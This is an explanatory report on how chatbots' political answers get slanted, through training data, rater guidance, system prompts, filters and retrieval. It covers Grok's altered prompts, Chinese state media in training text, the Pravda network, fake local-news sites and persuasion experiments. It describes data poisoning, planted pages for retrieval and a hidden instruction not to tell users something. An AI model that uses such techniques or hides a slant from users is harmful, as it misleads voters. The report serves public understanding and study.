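Dropping newspapers that favour the reform from the training data would be slow and imprecise. The model also learns about football and cookery from them, and nobody can predict exactly how its answers on pensions will change. But outsiders would struggle to detect the omission. Rafael Batista, who studies AI at Johns Hopkins University, points out in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that AI companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources. People with no access to the company can also influence the training data. A state, for instance, can flood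 the web with its own media.

Later training is more precise. When people compare the model's draft answers, the company can tell them to prefer those that dwell on the reform's cost. The model will then tend to bring up cost even in answers to questions that nobody anticipated. Their guidelines could leak, but the product itself contains no written instruction to find.

A line in the system prompt can have a similar effect within minutes, though users sometimes coax a chatbot into revealing its prompt. Filters are separate programs that check a question or a finished answer and block whatever matches a rule. The owner could use one to stop the chatbot from discussing the reform, but not to make it argue against the reform. The owner could also change the search that the chatbot runs before it answers, so that think tanks that oppose the reform rank above those that support it. The chatbot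 would cite only real sources, and readers could check them all without learning which others the search had passed over.

### When nobody can say where a lean comes from

An outsider who notices that a chatbot's answers lean one way often can't tell which of these means produced the lean, or whether anyone intended it. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, reported asking two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor. It told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, named Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named Democrats in 97%.

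Parikh then switched off web search for a sample of 30 races. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined to choose five times. Grok declined 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three races. He concluded that GPT's preference came mostly from its parameters, while Grok's depended on its search terms and sources. With search on, a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT drew heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. OpenAI has content partnerships with the last three, though the test does not show that these deals affected GPT's choice of sources.

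The test doesn't show that anyone at either company ordered a lean. GPT's lean could have come from the mix of text it learned from, or from the tastes of the people who rated its answers. The percentages are also a poor measure of how strong the leans are. A model that always rates one party's candidate slightly above the other's will name that party every time if it has to choose.

OpenAI objected that Convovo had used its API, which connects other companies' software to the model, and that ChatGPT itself declines to tell people how to vote. Parikh said that simple prompts could get round that refusal and that the recommendations then largely matched his earlier results. But OpenAI's objection has some merit. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) points out that tests through an API can miss what users of the consumer product see, including answers that draw on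 earlier conversations.

### Grok's changing instructions

The best-documented cases of a changed system prompt all come from xAI, which Musk founded and which makes Grok. Users of X, the social network he owns, can tag Grok under a post and get a public reply.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had instructions to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or President Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed a rogue employee and said the company had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. The company said the employee had previously worked at OpenAI.

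Removing the instruction did not bring back Grok's earlier answers, which had named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok no longer named them in tests in April, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspects retraining or some other hidden adjustment. An ordinary model update or different search results could have had the same effect, and nobody outside xAI could check the cause.

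In the early hours of 14 May, someone changed the prompt again. Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers that Musk had repeatedly promoted. It brought this up in reply to a picture of a dog and a question about a baseball player. When users complained, it apologised and then returned to the subject. Grok also told users that it had instructions to treat the genocide as real, though a chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence.

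xAI called the change unauthorized and a violation of its policies. Whoever made it had got round the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that no employee could change them without review, and set up a team to monitor the answers around the clock. It did not disclose who had made the change, *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports.

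On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests this may have been a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly instructed Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general. If so, an instruction aimed at one subject changed Grok's answers on another that its writer may never have considered.

In early July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". In its published prompt, xAI now instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to mention this to users. That weekend, Grok told a user that Jewish executives dominated the major film studios and influenced their content, according to the MS NOW opinion piece *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*. By 8 July, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI suspended its replies that evening.

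Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports the company's explanation. An update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. By removing instructions and testing the results, xAI traced the behaviour to a few lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremists. This may well explain the worst replies, but it can't explain the one about film studios, which Grok posted before the update.

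xAI attributed the February change to a former OpenAI employee, did not say who made the May change, and described the July failure as a coding error. None of these accounts shows that Musk ordered anything. But they all come from his own company, and the February change protected him, while the May change made the chatbot repeat a claim he had promoted.

These episodes became public because they were clumsy. If the May instruction had affected only answers about South African land policy, replies about a dog and a baseball player would not have exposed it, and it might have lasted much longer. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often companies steer their chatbots.

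Since then, xAI has marketed Grok as different from other chatbots. In February 2026, Musk warned that people would be ruled by an "insufferably woke and sanctimonious AI" unless Grok won, according to Newsmax's *Musk* (2026). He posted examples in which only Grok gave a flat "no" when asked whether America is on stolen land. An xAI spokesperson described the new version as "the only non-woke AI in existence" and as built to pursue "maximum truth", according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. Users who have seen this marketing can allow for a slant, although xAI presents Grok as free of one.

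The published prompts may also be incomplete. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* reports that Convovo found about 1,240 extra tokens (words or fragments of words) in every request to Grok through the API, which the researchers could neither see nor remove. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) raises the possibility that these are hidden instructions, but they could also be harmless technical text, such as directions for using the search tool. The company did not comment before publication.

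### Chinese rules on what a model may answer

In China the pressure comes from the state, and much of it is written down. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, took effect on 1 November 2025. A 2024 version from TC260, the committee responsible for cybersecurity standards, listed more than 30 risks, including some that are familiar elsewhere, such as copyright infringement and leaks of personal data. It also included guidelines for answering questions about China's political system and history.

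The rules cover several of the five means of control. For training data, a 2023 draft required developers to blacklist any source if more than 5% of its content was illegal or inappropriate, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. A draft standard published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates such documents, lists violations of "Socialist Core Values" among the risks in training data. For filters, the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions reports that providers must keep a library of banned keywords and update it weekly. The 2024 version also has a section on test questions that check what a model refuses to answer.

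Written rules don't show how the models behave, and CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Counting refusals isn't enough to find out, since a model may refuse political questions only because it is cautious about everything. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) sets out a way to separate the two, using four Chinese and four American models and 58 pairs of political and non-political requests of similar severity. The quantity of interest is:

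Political gap = (Chinese refusals, political − non-political) − (US refusals, political − non-political)

If Chinese models refused 60% of the political requests and 40% of the others, and American models refused 35% and 30% (invented figures), the gap would be 20 − 5, or 15 percentage points. Subtracting each group's refusal rate for the other requests removes the effect of general caution. The result can only be so certain with eight models, because there are just 70 ways to label four of them "Chinese". Even if country made no difference, the true labels would give the largest gap by chance once in 70 times.

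The method of control also determines how far such rules reach. A filter on a Chinese company's servers affects only people who use that service. If the company instead trains the restriction into a model that others can download, it affects anyone who runs the model, such as a newspaper in Nairobi or a ministry in Lima, unless someone there finds the restriction and trains it out.

### "Preventing Woke AI" in the United States

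On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok's praise of Hitler, President Trump signed an executive order on political bias in AI. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025) allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that it doesn't manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

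The order applies to government purchasing, and it states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt or other documents, without handing over the model's parameters. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

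In December the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply this. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), they must ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. They may also ask about system prompts, filters, bias test results, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. An agency that asks only for the minimum may never see the system prompt, where Grok's political instructions were.

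Supporters see the order as a demand for neutrality, and there is evidence for the bias that worries them. Researchers at the Hoover Institution had people judge answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that, on average, people perceived at least a slight left-wing slant in every model, and that even Democrats noticed it. Answers seemed more neutral when the researchers told the models to be neutral, which suggests that companies can reduce the slant. But the study measured perception, and an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes the facts. The researchers were cautious about regulation.

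Critics reply that officials will decide what counts as neutral. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, argues that agencies will withhold contracts from companies that don't follow the government's own definition, and that the order will promote censorship. There are grounds for concern in the order's text, which names DEI as its only example of dogma and classes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump said at the time that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. A company that wants federal contracts might reasonably conclude that it is safer to err toward a right-wing slant than a left-wing one. If it sells the same model to everyone, the public will get that slant too.

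Later documents are closer to the supporters' reading. OMB left out the words "such as DEI". According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a draft contract clause from June 2026 also dropped its reference to DEI and would require the government to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract.

The critics have a better argument about enforcement. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) recounts that a coalition that included her organisation complained to OMB that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its replies about "white genocide" and the Holocaust. The government went on expanding its use of Grok, including on a Defense Department platform open to more than three million people. OMB's guidance exempts national security systems, which may cover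 some of that use, and agencies need to amend existing contracts only where practicable. Even so, officials who can enforce a neutrality rule against one company and ignore it for another have influence over both. Hickok adds that vendors largely assess themselves and that users' complaints usually go to the vendor.

### What a hidden slant did to people's choices

These efforts to control chatbots matter politically only if a slant changes what people think or do. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested this on 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. Each person talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Without telling participants, the researchers put an instruction in front of every message that made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral.

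In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They made a first allocation, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final one. The table shows how the shares changed, in percentage points, when the chatbot leaned against the participant's party.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
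| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Every change was in the direction of the chatbot's bias. The differences from people who used the neutral version were statistically significant for education and veterans among the Democrats, and for education and public safety among the Republicans. On average, a Democrat who had first given education 30% of the money would have ended up giving it about 24%.

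The slanted chatbots emphasised different things from the neutral one, though their persuasion techniques weren't noticeably different. The conservative version talked about keeping citizens safe and supporting veterans, and the liberal version about a more equitable society. Fact-checking is a poor defence against this because each of those points can be true.

Participants also discussed obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot became more favourable to conservative positions than Democrats who talked to the neutral one. On topics that liberals usually support, however, the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties to the left, and the liberal version had no further effect. Instructing a chatbot to be neutral evidently doesn't guarantee that its influence will be neutral,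 which is a problem for any government that requires neutrality.

Among those who had a slanted chatbot, 54% said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased, close to the 50% expected from random guessing between yes and no. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that those who noticed the bias were less affected by it. This evidence is weak because the groups were small and people judged the bias only after the conversation. People who said they knew more about AI than most seemed somewhat less affected, though only on some measures.

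The experiment used an old model and a fictional city, and measured opinions only right after the conversations, which averaged five exchanges. It can't show that a slanted chatbot would change a vote weeks later. Still, CITP Blog cites a later study by Lin and colleagues (2025) among the evidence that talking to chatbots may sway voters.

### If campaigns could buy the slant

Advertising could also let people who don't own a chatbot pay to influence its users. A labelled advertisement beside an answer would be the mildest form, because voters could discount it. If a campaign could instead pay to have its policy papers appear among the sources, or to have the answer stress one issue over another, the payment would have the same effect as a hidden instruction. Fisher and colleagues' results suggest that a change of emphasis might be enough to influence voters, even without false claims.

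A chatbot also learns things about its users that a newspaper or television channel doesn't. Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter interviewed by NPR, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, unless the candidate belongs to Trump's movement, and that he is on the left on immigration. A campaign that could aim advertisements at people with that combination of views would know which subject to raise with him and which to avoid. Rival campaigns' advertisements might partly cancel out if they could all buy them on the same terms, but the company that owns the chatbot would set the prices and decide who may buy.

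## How outsiders can tilt a model through the text it learns from and reads

People who neither own a chatbot nor govern its owner can still influence its answers through the text they publish.

A ministry that wants chatbots worldwide to speak well of its new dam could fill the web with favourable articles and wait for developers to train their next models on them. It could also publish a single page today that a chatbot's search is likely to find.

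| | Text absorbed in training | Pages retrieved when answering |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Months, until developers release a model trained on it | Minutes to hours |
| How long it lasts | As long as the model stays in use | Until the page disappears or better pages outrank it |
| Which answers change | Potentially any about the dam or the ministry | Those for which the search finds the page |
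| What the user sees | Nothing | Often a link |
| Remedy | Retraining the model | Blocking the site or publishing something better |

Since a page written for this week's searches may also end up in training data, the ministry's claims could outlast the page itself.

### Chinese state media in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated the training route in six studies. They started with writing they could trace to the Chinese state: 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

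In study 1 they looked for this writing in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset built from a large archive of web pages. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. For two texts that use each sequence only once, their measure works out as:

Similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in text A × sequences in text B)

The threshold for a match was 0.2, so an article with 500 sequences and a web page with 1,000 would need to have about 141 sequences in common. About 3.1 million pages matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese documents and roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Known government or news sites accounted for 12% of the matching pages, so a developer who excluded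 those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

Companies don't disclose what their commercial models were trained on, so study 2 tested what the models had memorised. Waight and colleagues took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of the state articles, gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each, and checked whether they produced the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text, so they had probably seen state writing in training. But a model that can complete a party slogan may still criticise the party when asked about it.

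In study 3, Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They took Llama 2 13b, an older model that anyone can download and that had learned from relatively little Chinese, and trained it further on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same topics from the same dates, or on a random sample of other Chinese web text. Then they compared its answers to 144 questions about China with those of the original model.

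After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democratic country. Answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean also became more favourable, probably because these languages share some written characters with Chinese.

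This study gives causal evidence because the researchers controlled which text they added. The figure of nearly 80% measures how often answers became more favourable, but not by how much. The researchers also added the articles late in the training of a model that had seen little Chinese. The same 6,400 articles would presumably have less effect among hundreds of millions of other Chinese documents. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but acknowledge that they can't know how closely the experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

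### The same question in two languages

In study 4, Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers that had been translated into a common language, without knowing which answer was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance.

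Waight and colleagues then used a language model as the judge so they could test more models. The gap between the languages was wider in the larger models, at 84.0% for GPT-4o against 72.6% for GPT-3.5, and 88.2% for Claude Opus against 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. In Study 5, they found the same pattern with questions that real people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party, 822 from ChatGPT logs and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

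Both studies show that the language of a question can change the answer, but neither shows that state media caused the difference. Chinese speakers might write more warmly about China than English speakers do even if no official told them what to write.

Study 6 extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government compared with answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom may differ in other ways that matter, such as how much text exists in their languages.

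Waight and colleagues concede that each result alone could have a more harmless explanation, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. The third study makes this plausible by showing that the proposed cause can produce the effect. But nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model without the state text to see whether its answers change.

The researchers believe the influence so far has been largely unintentional. States wrote for their own citizens and put the text online for free, while many independent newspapers charge for access or sue AI companies that use their work. A Chinese speaker in Vancouver who asks an American chatbot about the Communist Party may therefore get an answer influenced by articles that officials scripted for readers in China. The same mechanism can work without a government, and a small additional study of vaccination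 advice suggested that public health bodies also influence models this way.

Now that governments know this can happen, they have a reason to do it deliberately. They may not need an entire national press to do it, because a small number of planted documents can alter a model's behaviour.

### The replication on current models

The audits in *Nature* used models from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since repeated studies 2, 4 and 6 on current models and published the results on a companion website, outside the journal. Solomon Messing, a co-author, reports that every current model they tested still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed state media phrases much more often than the older ones.

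Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Lower press freedom therefore predicts very well which governments get more favourable answers in their country's own language. But the correlation doesn't show how large the slant is and, like the original study, doesn't settle what causes it.

One model in the replication, DeepSeek V4 Pro, strongly favoured China in English too. Its developer is a Chinese company, so the slant could come from the state's rules for chatbots, the training text or both. A model could have absorbed state media even if its answers show no gap between languages. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could remove the gap by having its software translate every question before answering, which would hide the influence without removing it.

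### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that pose as news outlets and publish in many countries. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* put their number at about 150 in 2025, and the Italian news site Decode39 has since reported nearly 300. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, said the network had "infected" Western AI tools. NewsGuard had asked ten leading tools about false claims from the network, and the tools repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

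NewsGuard attributed this to a deliberate tactic, often called grooming, of flooding the web with falsehoods so that they end up in training data or in the search results that chatbots read. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) disputed that explanation. It objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

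They ran their own test in April 2025, putting 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. They asked each question four times per chatbot in both Britain and Switzerland, for 416 answers in total. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim. Another measure, how often the chatbots cited a Pravda site, depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Questions | Answers | Cited a Pravda site |
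|---|---|---|
| Five from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five on obscure claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Almost all the citations came from Copilot, and only four of the 34 answers that cited the network used it to support a false claim. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite these sites mainly when there is a data void, meaning a lack of reliable coverage of the subject.

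Propaganda makes up a larger share of what a search can find when little else has been written about a subject. Suppose a propagandist publishes 16 articles about a candidate for parliament, and newspapers have published 400. The propagandist wrote about 4% of the articles a search could find. If the candidate is instead running for town council and the local paper has published two articles, the propagandist's share is 89%. Search engines rank pages rather than picking them at random, but they can only return a good article if someone has written one.

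The data-void explanation doesn't rule out manipulation, however. An invented event always starts out in a data void, because no honest reporter has covered it. In August 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". He had not, but six repeated the story as fact, The Decoder reports. Alyukov and colleagues themselves note that people may create voids on purpose. Their evidence better supports the conclusion that users seldom encounter such claims unless they ask about something very specific, but even that rests on only 13 questions, all asked in English on a single day.

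The spread of web search in chatbots has had mixed effects. In its August 2025 audit, NewsGuard found false information in 35% of chatbots' answers about current news, about twice the share a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, so the share of accurate answers must also have risen, from about half to 65%. Chatbots were now answering questions they would once have declined, some correctly and some incorrectly.

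A newer test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), compared chatbots with ordinary search engines, which people would otherwise use. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on recent falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, and they left a false claim completely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the ordinary links.

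Google objected that such questions are rare, and that some of the answers counted as failures had included useful context. The questions were in English, and Waight and colleagues' results suggest answers could be worse in other languages. The percentages from all these tests can't show whether chatbots are improving, because the researchers asked different questions and scored the answers differently.

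### A false accusation in Texas

The 2026 US midterm campaign provided an example of a data void in breaking news. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone posted a video, probably made with AI, in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. The analysis firm Graphika and other researchers tied it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos.

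The next morning, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter.

The tools stopped repeating the error after journalists debunked the video. When AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* tested them again, they cited professional fact-checkers. Google said its systems had quickly updated to show the latest reporting. Microsoft said there had been little reliable information at first, and that Copilot later identified the claim as fabricated.

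Retrieval made both the error and the correction possible within days. A model that had learned the accusation in training might have kept repeating it for months. But Texans were already voting while the false answers were available, and people who read one and left would not see the corrected answer unless they asked again. Nobody has published figures for how many voters asked about the accusation, so the effect on the election is unknown. It is also unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots, and the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the group may only have benefited from them incidentally.

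### Publicity and deception

Candidates have honest reasons to care about what chatbots retrieve. When Dustin Lloyd ran in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature, chatbots gave only basic information about him. When asked about the primary, one chatbot recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, for her focus on small businesses, which was also a priority of Lloyd's. After Lloyd added questions and answers about himself to his campaign website, the chatbot favoured him, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026).

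Chatbots can answer the same question differently from one day to the next, so a single before-and-after comparison doesn't prove that the website caused the change. It is still plausible, because when the research company Caucus AI added new content to Wikipedia, it found that content in a chatbot's answer about 12 minutes later.

Lloyd had used CampSight, a tool that reports what information chatbots have about a candidate and suggests changes. It belongs to a new industry, answer engine optimisation, whose firms try to get clients into chatbot answers much as older firms tried to get theirs to the top of search results. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines, who leads the team behind CampSight, says candidates have "an immense amount of control". Beth Simone Noveck, a professor at Northeastern University, told The New York Times that the models change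 too unpredictably for anyone to control the process easily. Haines has a product to promote, but both could be right about different candidates. Rewriting one page can change much of what a chatbot finds about someone with almost no press coverage, but not about a sitting senator.

Lloyd was doing ordinary publicity. He published information about himself under his own name, and anyone who followed the link could see whose site it was. Campaigns become deceptive when they publish falsehoods or hide who is speaking.

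A network of 37 websites did the second of these. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that ten of the sites posed as local news outlets, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. All 16 stories the Kalamazoo Beacon had published were about the Michigan candidate Sean McCann. Someone registered 36 of the 37 sites within eight minutes on 15 September. Nobody has established who runs them, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied any involvement.

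NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions about the ten races. It cited the network in 19 answers, 17 of which cited one of the fake local outlets. When NPR asked about five city council candidates in Michigan, ChatGPT cited one of the network's sites every time. Gemini cited none of the sites in the main test, although it declined to answer seven questions. NPR asked each question only once, so the counts could easily change if the test were repeated. Still, the gap between the two chatbots suggests that a company's choices about search make a large difference. Those choices don't prevent every error, since Gemini was among the tools that repeated the false claim about Talarico.

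The network's articles linked to voting records and mainstream news, and its claims about the candidates may often have been accurate. A fact-checker could therefore approve an article without noticing that it misled readers about who published it. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to tailor their message to chatbots, but that posing as news outlets crosses a line. She said the ethical course would be to disclose the funding, or at least to say that the sites are connected.

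A chatbot can also blur this line when the candidate has been honest. A voter who reads Lloyd's website knows that he wants their vote. If a chatbot turns the same text into a recommendation without saying that it came from his campaign, the voter may take it for an independent judgement. The fault then lies in how the chatbot presents its sources.

The people most eager to influence chatbots also make their pages the easiest for AI companies to use. All 37 sites explicitly allowed the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, while many news organisations block them because they take articles without sending back readers who bring in revenue. Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm, similarly reported in February 2026 that far-right sites and sites with very low factual standards had made themselves easier for AI tools to read than centre-left or highly factual outlets had.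 A newspaper that blocks these programs may be protecting its income, but chatbots can then draw on a site like the Kalamazoo Beacon instead.

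## How much chatbots change political opinions, and how well they advise voters

A voter in Michigan who reads something flattering about Sean McCann because ChatGPT found it in the Kalamazoo Beacon may not like him any better afterwards, or be more likely to vote for him. In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* each published a large study of how much a conversation with a chatbot changes people's political views. In both studies, researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, so the effects may differ when people ask an ordinary chatbot about politics.

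### Conversations about real candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) covered the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In the presidential experiment, 2,306 US citizens rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for one of the two, and then rated it again. The researchers told the model to be respectful, keep to facts and acknowledge the person's views, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* Nature Asia notes that participants knew the model would try to persuade them.

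Bailey and Torres (2025) report that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes. Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over two points towards him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Talking to a chatbot that argued for a person's own candidate slightly strengthened their preference.

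The shifts were larger elsewhere, averaging ten points in Canada (about 1,500 participants) and Poland (about 2,100). Scientific American reports that the largest shift came in an experiment with only 500 people, on the Massachusetts ballot measure. Americans had probably heard most of the arguments about Trump and Harris many times, whereas few people have a settled view on psychedelics law.

A shift of 3.9 points is small for one person. A Trump supporter who rated Harris 10 on the scale and moved by that amount would then rate her about 14, and would still vote for Trump. The average could also come from a few people changing a lot while many didn't move at all. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. Bailey and Torres put it at roughly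 four times the average effect of advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

The chatbots were told to keep to facts, but they were not equally accurate for both sides. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who discuss the two December studies in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, warn that a model may have more accurate information about one side than the other. It can then spread more falsehoods for one candidate than for the rival, even if its owner has told it to be truthful.

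### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, investigated what makes chatbots persuasive. In the study, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation. The researchers compared them with a control group who had no persuasive conversation, to exclude changes that would have happened anyway.

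The most persuasive standard model was the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which moved people's opinions by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 points and Grok 3 by 9.1, although both are thought to be considerably larger models. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved them by only 8.6. As far as the researchers could tell, the two versions of GPT-4o differed only in their later training. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, which is more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect to gain from training a model with a hundred times as much computation. Developers also set a chatbot's tone and its handling of politics in this later stage of training, so they may make it considerably more persuasive without meaning to.

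Small groups could also build a persuasive chatbot without the cooperation of a large AI company, though they would still need to get people to talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about six points to about nine, level with the older GPT-4o.

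Giving the model a participant's views, age, party and other details increased its effect by only 0.4 points. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that messages tailored to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results weaken the worry that a campaign could win over a chatbot's users by exploiting what they have told it, at least within a single conversation.

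The two teams disagree about whether conversation is more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for messages that drew people into an exchange, while Hackenburg and colleagues found a conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Argyle's team studied controversial issues in the United States and Hackenburg's studied a much broader set in the United Kingdom, which may partly explain the difference.

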